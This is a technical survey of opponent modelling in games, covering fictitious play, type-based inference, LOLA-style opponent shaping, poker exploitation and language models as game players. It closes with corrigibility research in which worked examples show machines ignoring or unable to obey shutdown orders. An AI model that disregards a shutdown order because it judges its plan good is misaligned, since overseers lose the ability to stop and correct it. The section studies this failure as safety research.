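In *fictitious play*, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player counts the opponent's past actions, takes the frequencies for the opponent's strategy and plays a best response to it. Suppose Ann and Bob play rock-paper-scissors this way. Both open with rock, and when two throws look equally good, they choose the one that comes first in the order rock, paper, scissors. Since they see the same history, they always make the same throw:

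| Round | Past throws (rock, paper, scissors) | Rock should earn | Paper should earn | Scissors should earn | Both throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | paper |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | paper |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | paper |
| 5 | 1, 3, 0 | −3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | scissors |
| 10 | 1, 3, 5 | 2/9 | −4/9 | 2/9 | rock |

Both players stay with scissors until round 9, then throw rock seven times, paper nine times and scissors eleven times, and so on. By the general formula in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025), after 900 rounds each has thrown rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times, close to the equilibrium. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) credits Robinson (1951) with proving that average play approaches equilibrium in every two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss.

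In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never settles. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) reports a simulation from Shapley's starting point. After a million rounds, one player had used the three actions 39%, 6% and 55% of the time, still far from equilibrium. Play doesn't settle because the runs of the same actions grow exponentially, so the latest run always makes up a large share of the history and pulls the averages away again. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each run is only two rounds longer than the one before, so it soon becomes a small part of the history.

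In one interpretation of the method, from *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), each player assumes the other uses the same mixed strategy in every round. Ann and Bob are both wrong, because both are adapting. Their averages still come out right, but their individual throws are so predictable that anyone who knew the method could beat either of them every round.

A program can detect some of its opponent's reactions by keeping separate counts for each situation, such as each outcome of the previous round. Rock-paper-scissors has nine such outcomes, but 6,561 combinations over four rounds, which is more than the number of rounds in the matches that Gal and Pfeffer's agent played. A program that tracks too few rounds misses patterns, while one that tracks too many has hardly any data on each combination. Albrecht and Stone describe two partial solutions from poker programs.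 One is to give more weight to recent actions. The other is to start by assuming that the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy, then adjust that model towards what the opponent actually does.

### Choosing from a list of opponents

In *type-based reasoning*, the agent starts with a fixed list of *types* that its opponent might be. The list may come from an expert or from earlier matches. Each type is a complete policy, which gives a probability for every action after any history, whereas Harsanyi's types are labels for what a player knows, wants and believes. After each opponent action, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the probability that the type gave to that action, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

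Suppose Ann's list for Bob has two types. The rock-lover throws rock with probability 1/2, and paper and scissors with probability 1/4 each. The copycat repeats Ann's previous throw with probability 0.8 and makes each of the other two with probability 0.1. She starts by giving each type a probability of 1/2:

| Ann's previous throw | Bob's throw | Probability if rock-lover | Probability if copycat | Ann's new probability for copycat |
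|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Paper | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Scissors | Scissors | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.91 |

If Ann has just thrown paper again, she expects Bob to throw paper with probability 0.75 and rock with probability 0.14, so she throws scissors and expects to earn about 0.62. She might never identify a copycat by simply counting his throws, because if she threw rock, paper and scissors equally often, so would he.

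The method can go badly wrong if the opponent isn't on the list. Suppose Bob throws whatever beats Ann's previous throw with probability 0.8, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Most of his throws have probability 0.1 under the copycat model, but every throw has probability at least 0.25 under the rock-lover model. Ann therefore becomes almost certain that Bob loves rock, and throws paper every round. He then throws scissors four times in five, and each time he does, her odds on the rock-lover model grow by a factor of 2.5.

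Like the monopolist with the wrong demand curve, Ann never finds out that all her hypotheses are wrong. A list of hypotheses can still be useful when none of them is exactly right. Albrecht and Stone cite an agent in a pursuit game that played well without the true types on its list, as long as the list included sufficiently similar ones.

A designer can also add adjustable types to the list, such as a copycat who copies at an unknown rate. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019) points out that this can break the condition behind Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. If Ann spreads her belief smoothly over all possible rates, she gives the true rate a prior probability of zero, so her predictions about the whole infinite game need not converge to the truth. Her predictions for the next throw can still become accurate, which is enough for most purposes.

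### Learning to recognise training partners

In *deep reinforcement learning*, a neural network learns from rewards which actions to take. Instead of writing a list of types, a designer can train the network with a varied set of partners. The network compresses what the agent has observed into an *embedding*, a short list of numbers that its policy uses as an extra input. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method called LIAM, in which a second network learns to reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions from the embedding. The embedding therefore has to contain information about that agent. During play, the agent calculates the embedding from its own observations and actions alone.

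*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether embeddings that help an agent predict its own future rewards also contain information about its opponent. In three games, a simple classifier given only these embeddings identified the opponent with accuracy well above chance, and more reliably than one given embeddings from an untrained network.

The classifier only had to tell the training opponents apart. A new opponent also gets an embedding, and the policy responds as it would to training opponents with similar embeddings. The method therefore relies on future opponents resembling past ones, and the embedding may not reveal when they differ.

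### Treating the opponent as a learner

An opponent that is also learning changes its policy in response to what the agent does. *Opponent-shaping* methods try to steer that change. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best known of these, LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of Ann's and Bob's policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. The gradient ∇₁V₁ lists how quickly V₁ changes with each of Ann's parameters. A *naive learner* treats the opponent as fixed and takes a step of size δ in the direction that raises her own payoff fastest:

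θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

LOLA assumes that Bob is about to take a step of this kind, equal to η∇₂V₂. Ann tries to maximise her payoff after his step, which is approximately

V₁ + (η∇₂V₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁

Differentiating this with respect to θ₁, while treating ∇₂V₁ as a constant, gives the LOLA update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

In the last term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in Ann's policy would alter Bob's next step, and ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in Bob's policy would affect Ann's payoff. Their product is what Ann gains by influencing his learning.

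In matching pennies, suppose Ann shows heads with probability *x* and Bob with probability *y*. Her expected payoff is (2*x* − 1)(2*y* − 1), and his is the negative of hers. A naive learner follows the gradient of her own payoff, which for Ann is 2(2*y* − 1). LOLA adds a shaping term, −8η(2*x* − 1), to account for her effect on Bob's next update, where η is Bob's learning rate. If *x* is 0.7 and *y* is 0.6, a naive Ann has a gradient of 0.4 and shows heads more often. With η = 0.2, the shaping term is −0.64 and the total is −0.24, so a LOLA Ann shows heads less often. She gives up an immediate gain because showing more heads would make Bob shift further toward tails.

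In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Ann's parameters include her probability of cooperating after Bob has cooperated. Raising this probability makes cooperation more rewarding for Bob, and Ann benefits when he cooperates, so the shaping term favours reciprocity.

Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs of a game that gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with probability 81.0% and averaged −1.06 per round, while pairs of naive learners played it with probability 20.8% and averaged −1.98.

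Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated less when they had to estimate each other's parameters from observed behaviour than when they could read them directly. They tested this in a game where taking any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2 points. About 80% of the coins the agents collected were their own colour when they had the true parameters, and about 60% when they estimated them.

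LOLA also assumes that the opponent is a naive learner with a known step size. When two LOLA agents meet, each is wrong about the other, like two level-1 players in the guessing game. *COLA* (2022) calls the result "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent expects to shape its opponent without having to adapt in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to agents that press ahead because they expect the opponent to respond. Assuming that the opponent uses LOLA doesn't necessarily help. Foerster and colleagues' second-order agent, which did so, earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, while two LOLA agents playing each other earned −1.04 each.

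Later methods learn how opponents respond instead of assuming a rule for it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied this idea to two copies of a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it. The copies played five consecutive 20-round episodes of a game. One copy, the naive learner, updated its parameters after every episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after all five, so its training rewarded it for the effects of its actions on the naive learner's later behaviour.

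In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners each earned 1.00 per round, while the shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. In matching pennies, the shaper won 0.99 per round. The results held for opponents with different starting tendencies, but those opponents all used the same learning algorithm, so the shaper depends on future opponents learning as its training partners did.

Shaping can also lead to cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against random fixed policies, and had to work out its opponent's strategy from the moves. In 10 training runs, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. When the researchers told the agents whom they were facing, or removed the fixed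 policies, the agents ended up defecting.

The researchers' explanation is that an agent that adapts to its opponent during a match is open to exploitation. They tested this by freezing one such agent and training a second against it. The second learned to draw the first into cooperating on unfair terms. When two of these exploiters then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that already know their opponent's identity don't need to adapt during the match, so this pressure never develops.

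### Language models that infer strategies

A language model can do type-based reasoning in response to a prompt. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), the model is given the rules, the history and a menu of strategies, and is prompted to sample one according to its beliefs about the opponent. The agent then simulates its own options against that strategy, much as in Thompson sampling. *SAGE* (2026) describes an agent for Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. In one match, the agent assigned 99.9% probability to its opponent always bidding the value of the prize. It therefore bid 2 for a prize of 1 and won with a low card, whereas the equilibrium strategy bids 1 with probability 91%.

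Winning doesn't show that an agent has an accurate model of its opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tests the two separately in a hide-and-seek version of matching pennies, in which a language model plays 20 matches of 50 rounds in each main condition. Its opponents include algorithms that predict its next move, some by learning its habits and some by modelling it as a learner. The researchers could therefore calculate each opponent's exact beliefs and how likely it was to choose each action.

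Initial training on examples of good actions improved the model Qwen2.5-7B's play against one of the more sophisticated opponents, in one version from −13.5 to 2.3 points per match as the seeker. Another version also improved, but its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always guessing one half. A model can play well with poor probability estimates because it only needs to know which action is more likely.

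Training the model directly on the opponents' action probabilities reduced the error to 0.012 when the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings, but the error was 0.052 when the prompt omitted them. Leaving these details out of half the training examples helped, but not for every opponent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also did better when researchers told it what its opponent believed. On 54 decisions from recorded matches, it chose the best action 96.3% of the time with the true belief, compared with 66.7% when it relied on its own estimate. In a separate test, its estimates of opponents' beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess. The improvement overstates what GPT-5.4 can do with a good model of its opponent, because knowing which move an opponent expects nearly reveals the opponent's reply. The failure to infer the belief is stronger evidence, though it comes from a single game with two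 actions.

In these experiments, agents learn about their opponents only from their moves. Albrecht and Stone mention a 2013 system by Cadilhac and colleagues that inferred players' preferences from their negotiation dialogues and used those preferences to predict actions. Language models are well suited to interpreting dialogue, but a player loses less by misrepresenting her preferences in a message than by making a move that hurts her own position.

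An agent may correctly identify its opponent's strategy but abandon that inference before it acts. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines one round in which a language model faced a tit-for-tat player. The model's written reasoning began by correctly suggesting tit-for-tat, but within the first 6% of the text it was considering whether the opponent was trying to punish or exploit it. The model then rejected its first hypothesis and defected.

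## What a wrong model of an opponent costs

Ann mistook Bob for a rock-lover, who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, so she threw paper every round. Paper would have earned her 0.25 per round against a real rock-lover, but 80% of the time Bob threw whatever beat her previous throw, so she lost 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per round on average. If he had thrown scissors every time, she would have lost 1 per round.

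The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much it loses, relative to the value of the game, against the opponent best suited to beat it. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, so always throwing paper has an exploitability of 1, and throwing each option with probability 1/3 has an exploitability of 0. Most opponents will win less than this against Ann, but she can calculate exploitability without guessing anything more about Bob.

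If Bob may instead be the worst possible opponent, playing paper is worthwhile only if her model has a probability above 0.8 of being right. The calculation is the same as in Vane's hypergame expected utility.

### Hedging a doubtful model

Ann can compromise between paper and equal thirds. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, find such compromises by solving a modified game, in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play as he likes. They call the player's equilibrium strategy in this game the *restricted Nash response*.

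Suppose Ann throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. She earns (*b* − *c*)/4 against the rock-lover. If Bob can choose his throw freely, he can hold her to *c* − *a* by throwing paper or to *a* − *b* by throwing scissors. If she is willing to lose at most *L* in the worst case, *b* can exceed *a* by at most *L*, and *a* can exceed *c* by at most *L*. So *b* − *c* is at most 2*L*, and her gain against the rock-lover is at most *L*/2. She achieves this by starting from equal probabilities and moving *L* from scissors to paper.

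At *L* = 1/3 she has stopped throwing scissors. To throw more paper she has to throw less rock, which was protecting her against scissors, so each further unit of risk adds only 1/8 to her gain, compared with 1/2 before. The gain counts with probability *p* and the risk with probability 1 − *p*. Giving up scissors is worthwhile if *p*/2 is more than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 2/3. Giving up rock as well is worthwhile if *p*/8 is more than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 8/9.

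| Probability that Bob follows the model | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain against the rock-lover | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The strategy in the middle row earns two thirds of the possible gain with a third of the risk. At *p* = 0.8, where paper only breaks even, this strategy earns 0.8/6 − 0.2/3, or about 0.07 per round.

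If *p* is below 2/3, Bob can use his free throws to hide the bias completely. If *p* is 0.5, for example, he can throw rock on a sixth of those throws, and paper and scissors on five twelfths each, so that overall he throws all three equally often. If *p* is above 2/3, the model alone makes him throw rock more than a third of the time, and he can't compensate.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response does. The restricted response maximises *p* times the payoff against the model plus (1 − *p*) times the worst-case payoff, so any strategy that earns more against the model must have a lower worst-case payoff, which makes it more exploitable. By comparison, a player who chose paper with probability 1/3 each round and otherwise played the equilibrium strategy would also risk 1/3 but would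 gain only 1/12.

The idea of limiting the worst-case loss came from *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004), which examined what happens to a modeller facing an opponent it cannot model. According to Johanson and colleagues, McCracken and Bowling's method had only been practical for rock-paper-scissors.

### The cost in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested best responses and restricted Nash responses in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They watched seven poker programs play, typically for 5 million hands each, and modelled each program by counting its actions. They then computed both responses to each model, choosing *p* so that the restricted Nash response's exploitability was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand.

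Every counter-strategy played all seven programs and an eighth that was close to equilibrium. The table gives results for four of the seven. The columns for "the others" average the results against the seven programs that the counter-strategy was not built for:

| Built to beat | Best response: against its target | Best response: against the others | Restricted: against its target | Restricted: against the others | Near-equilibrium: against the same others |
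|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 59 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 58 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 54 |

Best responses did very badly against programs they weren't built for. The one built for A60 lost 701 per hand to A80, nearly as much as it would have lost by folding every time. The restricted responses, which hedge against a wrong model, won on average even against such programs, but all seven won less from them than the near-equilibrium program did.

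The weaker the suspected opponent, the less sure a player needs to be of facing it before trying to exploit it. The near-equilibrium program won 36 from PsOpti4 and 93 from A60. If the alternative is an opponent like the others in the table, a best response to PsOpti4 is worthwhile only if the player is at least 69% sure of facing it, while the restricted response is worthwhile from 31%. For A60, which makes far bigger mistakes, the thresholds are 20% and 8%.

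A model that is only slightly wrong can also reduce winnings. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differ only in how long it ran. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, while the best response to S1239 won 106. The gap was smaller for the restricted responses, which won 105 and 111, because a hedged strategy attacks only the weaknesses that the two programs share.

More recent learned models still misjudge opponents. *StratFormer* (2026) describes a neural network that models poker opponents as it plays. The network won more than the equilibrium strategy did against 8 of 12 test opponents, and averaged 0.106 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) more per hand across all 12. It did much worse than the equilibrium strategy against an opponent that rarely folds, apparently because it bluffed too often. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*,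 Ganzfried (2025) considers the success of opponent modelling in games with hidden information quite limited so far.

### Opponents who feign a pattern

An opponent can also cause the errors in a player's model of it. This is called the "being taught and exploited" problem, a name that *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces to a 2007 paper by Tuomas Sandholm.

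Suppose Ann plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability for 40 rounds while she counts Bob's throws. Bob pretends to favour rock, throwing 20 rocks, 10 papers and 10 scissors. Ann then starts playing a best response to her counts, and Bob switches to scissors. Paper looks at least as good to her as rock until she has seen more than five extra scissors, so she keeps playing it and loses six rounds in a row. If Bob had kept up the act for 400 rounds in the same proportions, she would have lost 51. The act didn't lower his expected score, because Ann was playing all three moves equally often.

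Ann can avoid this by risking only what Bob's mistakes have already given her. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) bases its method on this idea. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no exploitation could be safe, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023). The 2015 paper calls an opponent's strategy a *gift* if it earns less than the opponent's equilibrium payoff against some equilibrium strategy. Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every strategy earns 0 against the only equilibrium strategy, which plays each move a third of the time. If Ann accepts no risk, she must therefore keep playing that strategy even when Bob always throws rock, and she gives up the point per round that paper would win.

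Suppose that a player who throws too late forfeits the round. If Bob does this while Ann is playing equal thirds, he gives away a whole point. Ann keeps a running total *k* of such gifts, starting at 0. Each round, she plays the strategy that does best against her model of Bob among those with exploitability of at most *k*. Jeary and Turrini describe this rule as "risk what you've won in expectation". After one forfeit, *k* is 1 and she can throw paper. If Bob throws scissors, *k* drops to 0 and she goes back to equal thirds. If he throws rock, *k* rises to 2. When she randomises, she updates *k* by her average payoff against his throw, so that lucky wins don't count as gifts. Her expected total never falls below the value of the game, and Bob can recover only what he gave away to deceive her.

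Jeary and Turrini extend the method to players who know only an approximate equilibrium, measuring safety against the worst case of the player's own starting strategy. They tested it in variants of Kuhn poker, a game with one card per player, over 40,000 matches of 1,000 hands. One opponent played at random for 100 hands and then switched to a best response. In the variant with four bet sizes, the method earned 0.0024 per hand against this opponent, compared with −0.0176 for an unchanging near-equilibrium strategy. The player they controlled moves first, which is a disadvantage, so the value of the game to that player is −0.0556. A version that saved its exploitation for the end of the match earned −0.0287, less than the near-equilibrium strategy. This opponent loses a lot during its random phase, so it is an easier test than an opponent who feigns a pattern without losing anything by it.

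Ge and colleagues also allow a player any new strategy that is no more exploitable than the starting one. In their example, a player throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the opponent always throws scissors. Switching to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 leaves exploitability at 1/4 and raises the player's payoff from −1/4 to 1/4. This definition suits large games, where nobody can compute an exact equilibrium, but its guarantee is weaker for a player who starts with a worse strategy.

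In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) describe an agent that treats an opponent's habit as real only when the evidence clearly separates it from equilibrium play. The agent then computes a restricted response and, before using it, calculates exactly how much the best possible opponent could win against it. If that amount exceeds a fixed limit, the agent discards the strategy. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but cannot push its expected loss over the limit.

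In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, the agent won 6.2 times as much against 24 scripted opponents as a method that waits until it has enough evidence to exploit them fully. Another method used the same model but switched at random between the equilibrium and a best response. Its exploitability was 2.04, more than 13 times the limit. The coin flip between paper and equal thirds has the same problem on a smaller scale.

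The limit applies to each hand, so an agent allowed to lose 0.15 chips per hand could lose 120 on average over an 800-hand match against a skilled opponent. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule limits the total loss instead. Li and Huang's check also requires a game small enough to search completely. In short matches of their largest game, the agent often gathered too little evidence to exploit anyone.

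### When the true type is missing

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives an example in which a player never completes her task because her list of possible opponent types, or ways the opponent might behave, is wrong. Ann and Bob each choose left or right every turn, and Ann's task is to choose the same side as Bob. Bob alternates, starting with left. If Ann's only hypothesis is that he alternates starting with right, she picks the wrong side every turn while expecting to match him.

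A list of types can be just as inaccurate and do no harm. Suppose Ann considers two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each mispredicts roughly half of Bob's moves. But both types and Bob go right on the second turn, so Ann finishes by then whatever probabilities she gives the types.

Bayesian updating only compares hypotheses with one another, so Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test to check during play whether the observed actions could plausibly have come from the hypothesised type. They also suggest adding to the list a model that learns from scratch, because it would eventually predict Bob correctly.

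A poor initial guess about an opponent's type can lower an agent's long-run payoffs even when the true type is among those it considers. Albrecht and colleagues ran an agent on 78 two-player games, giving it the opponent's true type and nine randomly generated ones. The agent often identified the true type within three to five rounds, but its initial probabilities still affected its long-run payoffs because they influenced its first moves, which influenced how the opponent went on to play.

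### Partners who agree only with themselves

In cooperative games, a player can be wrong about a partner who wants exactly what she wants. Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, both get a reward of 1 for any of the first nine levers or 0.9 for the tenth. A program that trains with a copy of itself will settle on one of the nine, since the copy always makes the same choice. Two programs trained separately will probably settle on different levers, and match only one time in nine. Both would do better to pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one a stranger could also single out.

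Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues reported that a leading learning method averaged about 24 out of 25 in *self-play*, where each agent plays with the partner it trained with. In *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method, the average was about 2.5. Each pair had developed its own meanings for the hints, so agents misread hints from partners they hadn't trained with.

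Hu and colleagues trained agents to ignore arbitrary distinctions, like those between the nine equal levers, and to predict their own cards as an additional task. Cross-play scores rose to about 22, while self-play scores barely changed. You therefore can't tell from self-play scores how an agent will do with a new partner. Cross-play is a better test, but it is probably easier than playing with people because the partners all learned by the same method.

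### Assuming the wrong kind of learner

Opponent-shaping methods lose some of their advantage if the opponent doesn't learn as they assume. In matching pennies, suppose Ann uses LOLA, but Bob never learns and always shows heads with probability 0.6. Ann would earn 0.2 per round by always showing heads. With a learning rate of 0.2 for Bob in her formula, her update for a probability *x* of heads is proportional to 0.4 − 1.6(2*x* − 1), so she settles at *x* = 0.625 and earns only 0.05. She is holding back to avoid provoking a reaction that never comes. (The mistake has a benefit, since her exploitability is 0.25 instead of 1.)

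Outside zero-sum games, adapting to an opponent can hurt a player even when her model of him is correct. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose to yield or push. If both yield, each gets 4. If only one pushes, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both push, neither gets anything. When Bob always pushes, Ann's best response is to yield and accept 1. But if Bob knows that she adapts, he gains by always pushing, because her accurate model of him leads her to yield. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents an algorithm that adapts to several classes of opponent but punishes signs of exploitation. In this game, if Bob always pushes, Ann could punish him by pushing a quarter of the time. Bob would then average 3.75, less than the 4 he could get if both yielded, and Ann would average 0.25 less per round than if she always yielded.

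Hedging also works differently in these games, because an opponent who pursues his own payoff may have no reason to minimise Ann's. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini have the agent set one number for its confidence in a prediction and another for the loss it will tolerate if the prediction is wrong. In *The Gift Exchange Game*, Damer, Gini and Rosenschein (2019) instead search by computer for the best ways to steer a learning opponent towards an action the agent prefers.

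### Language models as opponents

Language models lose money to anyone who models them well. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six in a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes, where the equilibrium requires players to randomise. For each prompt, the researcher chose an opponent's action using half of a model's replies and measured how well it did against the other half. The gains, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, were:

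| Model | Without a randomiser | With a randomiser |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 |

Access to a randomiser reduced the gains for every model. The remaining gains for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researcher designed this analysis after reading the replies, so the exact figures need confirmation, but the drop is large and consistent.

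A language model can get this protection without predicting its opponent, which is useful because such predictions can be as poor as GPT-5.4's were in Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiments. Under the restricted Nash response, a player with so little reason to trust its model of the opponent should stay close to the equilibrium strategy.

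## AI agents with wrong models of their situation

Even a language model that keeps to the equilibrium strategy has to know which game it is playing. We might expect capable AI systems to get this right, since an agent that is wrong about the world should do badly in it. Two theorems make this expectation precise, and their assumptions show how far we can rely on it.

### What capable agents must know

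Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. They measure how good the decisions are by *regret*, the gap between the agent's expected payoff and the best possible one.

The proof infers probabilities from the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor gets 1 for treating an infection correctly and 0 otherwise, and one infection in five on her ward is bacterial, so she treats every infection as viral. If she is then told that a share *m* of her patients comes from another ward, where every infection is bacterial, she should start treating everybody for bacteria when *m* + 0.2(1 − *m*) reaches one half, at *m* = 0.375. An observer who sees her switch there can use the same equation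 to recover the one-in-five rate on her own ward.

The observer can find causal relationships by changing other quantities. For example, if cleaning the ward moves the doctor's switching point, cleanliness affects the kind of infection. A doctor with a regret of up to 0.04 might switch anywhere between 0.35 and 0.4, so the observer's estimate could be between 17% and 23%. In general, when the regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it.

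The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, though the agent is told what has changed. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This excludes the game in which an AI system mistakes an honesty test for a capability test, because the system's report influences what the tester does. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases. The theorem also doesn't cover changes to the set of variables, which an unaware player would need to cope with.

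Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents whose actions do change the environment. Their agent can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to *n* steps, and on every goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its choices reveal the probability *P* of each effect of each action, with an error of at most

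√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

In this method, an observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and watches which it pursues. For example, a robot might have to choose between making a sticky door open at most 30 times in 100 tries and making it open more often than that. The observer can vary the number 30 to find where the robot's choice changes, and so estimate how often the door opens.

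With δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, the error bound is about 0.07 for an effect that occurs half the time. For an effect that occurs one time in a hundred, it is about 0.015, which exceeds the probability itself, so the agent might perform this well while treating the effect as impossible. Agents that care only about the next step need no such model. Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is best for every immediate goal whatever the probabilities, so nobody could learn the probabilities from it.

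This theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment. Many facts that matter in games are hidden, such as an opponent's intentions or whether an exercise is real. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) questions another assumption, that an agent performs uniformly well across all goals. It instead requires guarantees about particular effects of particular actions, which suggests that the agent's model is accurate in some places and poor in others.

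In a small experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the researchers could recover the environment's probabilities from the agents with a low average error. An agent can therefore have accurate general knowledge and still fail totally at a particular task. The theorems show only that an agent that does well everywhere must have a good model, so they don't guarantee that a usually competent agent will understand a particular situation correctly.

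### Errors about the person giving the orders

An *assistance game* has two players, a machine and a person. Both want to maximise the person's payoff, but only the person knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) used this idea to work out when a machine should let somebody switch it off. The machine treats its estimate of the payoff as uncertain, so an order to stop gives it useful information.

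Whether a machine obeys an order to switch off depends on its prior probability that its plan is harmful. Suppose the plan is worth 1 to the person if it is good and −5 if it is harmful, and switching off is worth 0. The person gives the right order 99 times in 100. A machine with a prior of 1/10 raises its probability of harm to 11/12 when told to stop, and it stops. A machine with a prior of 1/1,000 raises it only to about 9%, so it concludes that the person has probably made a mistake. It expects to gain 0.91 − 5 × 0.09 = 0.46 by continuing, and it ignores the order. The machine needs a prior of at least about 1/500 to obey.

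*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises this problem with a different error. In its game, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. One machine in ten has a programming mistake that flips a sign, so that machine believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. No order from the person can make it choose the safe action, because the risky one looks better under both of its hypotheses. The average result is negative whatever orders the person gives, and adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem.

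Forcing the machine to obey the switch raises the average to 0.9, but only if the machine can't avoid the situation in which the switch works. Rewarding the machine for being switched off may give it a reason to switch itself off. Carey concluded that safety should depend on one small, carefully checked component, since nobody can expect to get the whole prior and payoff function right.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, reported that too much uncertainty about the payoff makes a machine perform badly, and suggested testing mechanisms other than uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all the standard conditions for accepting correction across a broad class of problems. It instead proposes separate objectives in strict order, so that the machine considers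 its task only after it has satisfied the safety objectives. The machine's obedience then doesn't depend on its opinion of the plan, but it still has to recognise a genuine order.

Today's language-model assistants don't calculate with an explicit prior over a person's goals, so these results apply to them only by analogy. The other classic error, being wrong about which options a person had, is closer to current practice.

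Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper one beside it. A robot watching her assumes she saw both, so it infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

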